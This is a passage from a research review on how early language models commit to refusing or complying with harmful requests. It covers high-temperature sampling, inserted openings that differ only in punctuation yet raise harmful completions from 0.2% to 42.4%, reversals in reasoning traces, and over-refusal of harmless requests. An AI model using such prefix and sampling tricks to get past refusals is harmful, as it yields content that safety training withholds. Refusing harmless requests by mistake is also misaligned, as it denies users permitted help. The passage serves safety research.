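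The experiment could not have shown what happens after a very unlikely opening. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers used a top-p setting of 0.8, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 80% and discards the rest. In the first worked example, the refusing token alone exceeds 80% at a temperature of 1 or 2, so this setting would discard the alternative that leads to most of the restricted responses. Estimating V for a model without such a cut-off requires sampling without one.

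A coherent non-refusal isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers measured harmful content separately, on prompts whose greedy response was a harmless answer. At a temperature of 2, a panel of three judge models labelled between 0.72% and 1.40% of the samples harmful, depending on the model. Most of those prompts were harmless requests, so the low figures don't apply to requests that a model normally refuses. The panel's errors could also account for these figures, since a false-positive rate of 1% would produce similar results.

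### Refusals with unusual openings

Refusal-gated decoding helps keep a model's greedy refusals when sampling at a high temperature. It starts a greedy response and checks after each token whether the text could still become a known refusal. If not, it discards the greedy text and samples a new response from the prompt. If the text matches a known refusal to the end, it returns the greedy response. At a temperature of 2, this raised the share of surviving greedy refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%, averaged over seven models and three benchmarks. When Llama-3.1-8B was going to answer, the check ruled out a known refusal after about 1.4 tokens on average.

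The speed of this check shows that the first tokens are a good predictor of whether the greedy response will be a refusal. It doesn't show that they cause the refusal, because the method never changes the opening and then continues from the changed version. When a greedy refusal began in a way the system didn't recognise, the system sampled a new response, and 21% to 40% of these samples, depending on the model, were not refusals. Under ordinary sampling, only about 8% of responses were not refusals when the greedy response was. Refusals with unusual openings therefore seem less stable, but the requests may also have been more ambiguous, which could explain both the unusual wording and the instability.

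In a few cases the opening pointed to the wrong outcome. Of 8,512 greedy refusals, 31 started as if the model would comply and refused later. The refusal came a median of 22 tokens into the response, and in 29 cases before any of the requested content. Sampling ten responses to each of these prompts at a temperature of 2 produced 310 responses, of which 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful. A greedy trace would show a refusal on all 31 prompts, even though one sampled response in ten was harmful. The responses stopped at 128 tokens, so the data would not include any later change of direction.

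Activations in the response can also be misleading. The researchers identified a feature (a pattern of activation) in one of Qwen2.5-7B's last layers that was associated with refusals. It was active at 56% of the first four positions when a sample repeated the greedy refusal opening, but at only 26% when the sample began with a known refusal in different words. The feature therefore seems to depend partly on wording, so a drop in its activity at some token would not be good evidence that V had risen there.

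### Openings that differ only in punctuation

Wang and colleagues found the most extreme difference between two openings. They inserted several short openings into responses to 200 unsafe requests and had the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, write the rest. Two of the openings differed only in punctuation and whitespace, but a judge model labelled 42.4% of the responses harmful after one and 0.2% after the other.

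Because the researchers inserted the opening, the comparison directly tests its effect. Each opening's contribution to V also depends on how often the model would write it unaided. Safety training could change both the probability of the opening and what follows it, so punctuation may not have the same effect in a chat model.

One of the two openings led to harmful responses about 200 times as often as the other, though someone reading them would have no reason to expect different outcomes. Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations after each opening with its activations on documents from its training data. Both openings made the activations more similar to those for written-out reasoning, so this comparison didn't reveal the difference either.

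A likely explanation is in the training data. In part of Olmo's training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples started with the same word, and inserting that word after a particular paragraph break greatly improved the base model's accuracy on maths problems. The researchers replaced the word with an unrelated one throughout the data and retrained the model. When the unrelated word was used as the opening, the retrained model's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. With the original opening, the retrained model's accuracy was 38.3%. A token can therefore acquire its effect from the kind of text that follows it in training, regardless of the token's meaning. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment for refusals, so this explanation is plausible but untested for the harmful responses.

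The effect also depended on where the word appeared. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph of a maths solution raised accuracy to between 69% and 71%, from 38% with no insertion. Inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. A token that helps at the start of a response can reduce accuracy later, so a jump measured at one position is a poor guide to the same token's effect elsewhere. Influential tokens can also appear late in a response. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, a letter inserted just before the model acted almost completely determined the action.

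### How early reasoning models settle on an outcome

Reasoning models reason at length before their final answer, so they have more chances to change course. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four of these models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Their main tests used 2,500 harmful requests, written to be difficult for safety-trained models, and 2,885 harmless requests that models might refuse by mistake.

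The researchers first trained a classifier to predict, from the activations at the first token of the reasoning, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 when calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests, so it must have done more than tell the two kinds apart. A classifier that received only the first word did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, which fits the results from Zhao and colleagues.

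Ri and colleagues conclude that the likely outcome can be identified before the model produces any visible reasoning. As with ForeSight, however, the classifier could succeed by detecting which prompts a model tends to refuse, so the result doesn't show that the first reasoning token affected the outcome.

Their second test used resampling. For each request, they generated eight reasoning traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of these answers that refuse, the variation at a cut is

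4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure is zero when all eight answers agree and one when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 at the first cut for all four models and fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues therefore describe the rest of the reasoning as completing a decision the model has already made.

The models had to answer immediately after each cut instead of finishing their reasoning, so the test shows only that the answers would usually agree if the reasoning stopped there. A trace could lead to eight refusals at 20% and eight compliant answers at 100%, and the variation would be zero both times. Estimating V at a cut would require the model to continue reasoning before it answered.

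An average below 0.2 is also consistent with many undecided cases. If 22% of the cuts led to refusal half the time and the rest always led to the same answer, the expected average would be about 0.19, because eight answers to an evenly divided case usually split unevenly. Eight answers would hardly ever include a rare outcome, so the average would barely reflect such outcomes.

Other results from the same study show that the reasoning does affect some outcomes. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without it. Reasoning changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. These changes didn't make any model consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

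Text inserted at the start of the reasoning can have an even larger effect. Ri and colleagues tested a defence that inserts a five-word safety reminder before the model begins to reason. Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance fell only from 26.5% to 22.5%. The reminder comes after the prompt, so it doesn't change the activations at the end of the prompt. Those activations can predict the outcome well under ordinary sampling even when a few inserted words would change it.

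### Evidence for late reversals

Reasoning often appears to switch back and forth between refusing and complying. To test whether these switches affect the answer, Ri and colleagues generated four reasoning traces for each of 500 requests and had three other language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one switch between refusal and compliance. The researchers then cut the trace before and after each switch and sampled 100 final answers from each cut.

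About three-quarters of the switches happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the share of refusals. A sentence that seems to reconsider a request is therefore weak evidence that V has changed.

The other 8% to 29% made a difference, and 87% to 98% of these moved the answers in the direction the new sentences suggested. If they had mostly been false positives, about half would have moved the answers the other way. Such changes occurred roughly once in every five to eleven traces, so real reversals are uncommon but frequent enough to justify looking past the opening. The true rate could be higher for rare restricted outcomes, because 100 answers on each side are too few to detect a rise in V from, say, 0.0001 to 0.01.

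Activations in some other models suggest a much later change. According to Ri and colleagues, *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful requests and kept a strong internal refusal signal through most of their reasoning, but that the signal dropped sharply just before the final answer. The drop could be a late reversal, or it could reflect the transition from reasoning to answering. Resampling from prefixes on both sides of the drop, with samples long enough for the model to finish its reasoning, would show whether V changes there.

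A weaker signal in the activations doesn't have to mean that the outcome has become less certain. In the four models that Ri and colleagues tested, the difference between the activations of refusing and complying traces was large at the start of the reasoning, shrank in the middle and grew again at the end, while the sampled answers became steadily more consistent.

### Diffusion language models

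When a model writes from left to right, every sampled token stays in the prefix and can influence all the text that follows. Diffusion language models can generate tokens in other orders. In a common design, the response starts as a series of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and turns the others back into blanks. It can therefore predict a harmful token and then discard it.

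To trace an outcome in such a model, a researcher would estimate V from a partly filled response instead of a prefix. The order in which the model fixes tokens would then matter, as well as their position in the text. For example, the model could fix a decisive token near the end before it fixes any of the opening words.
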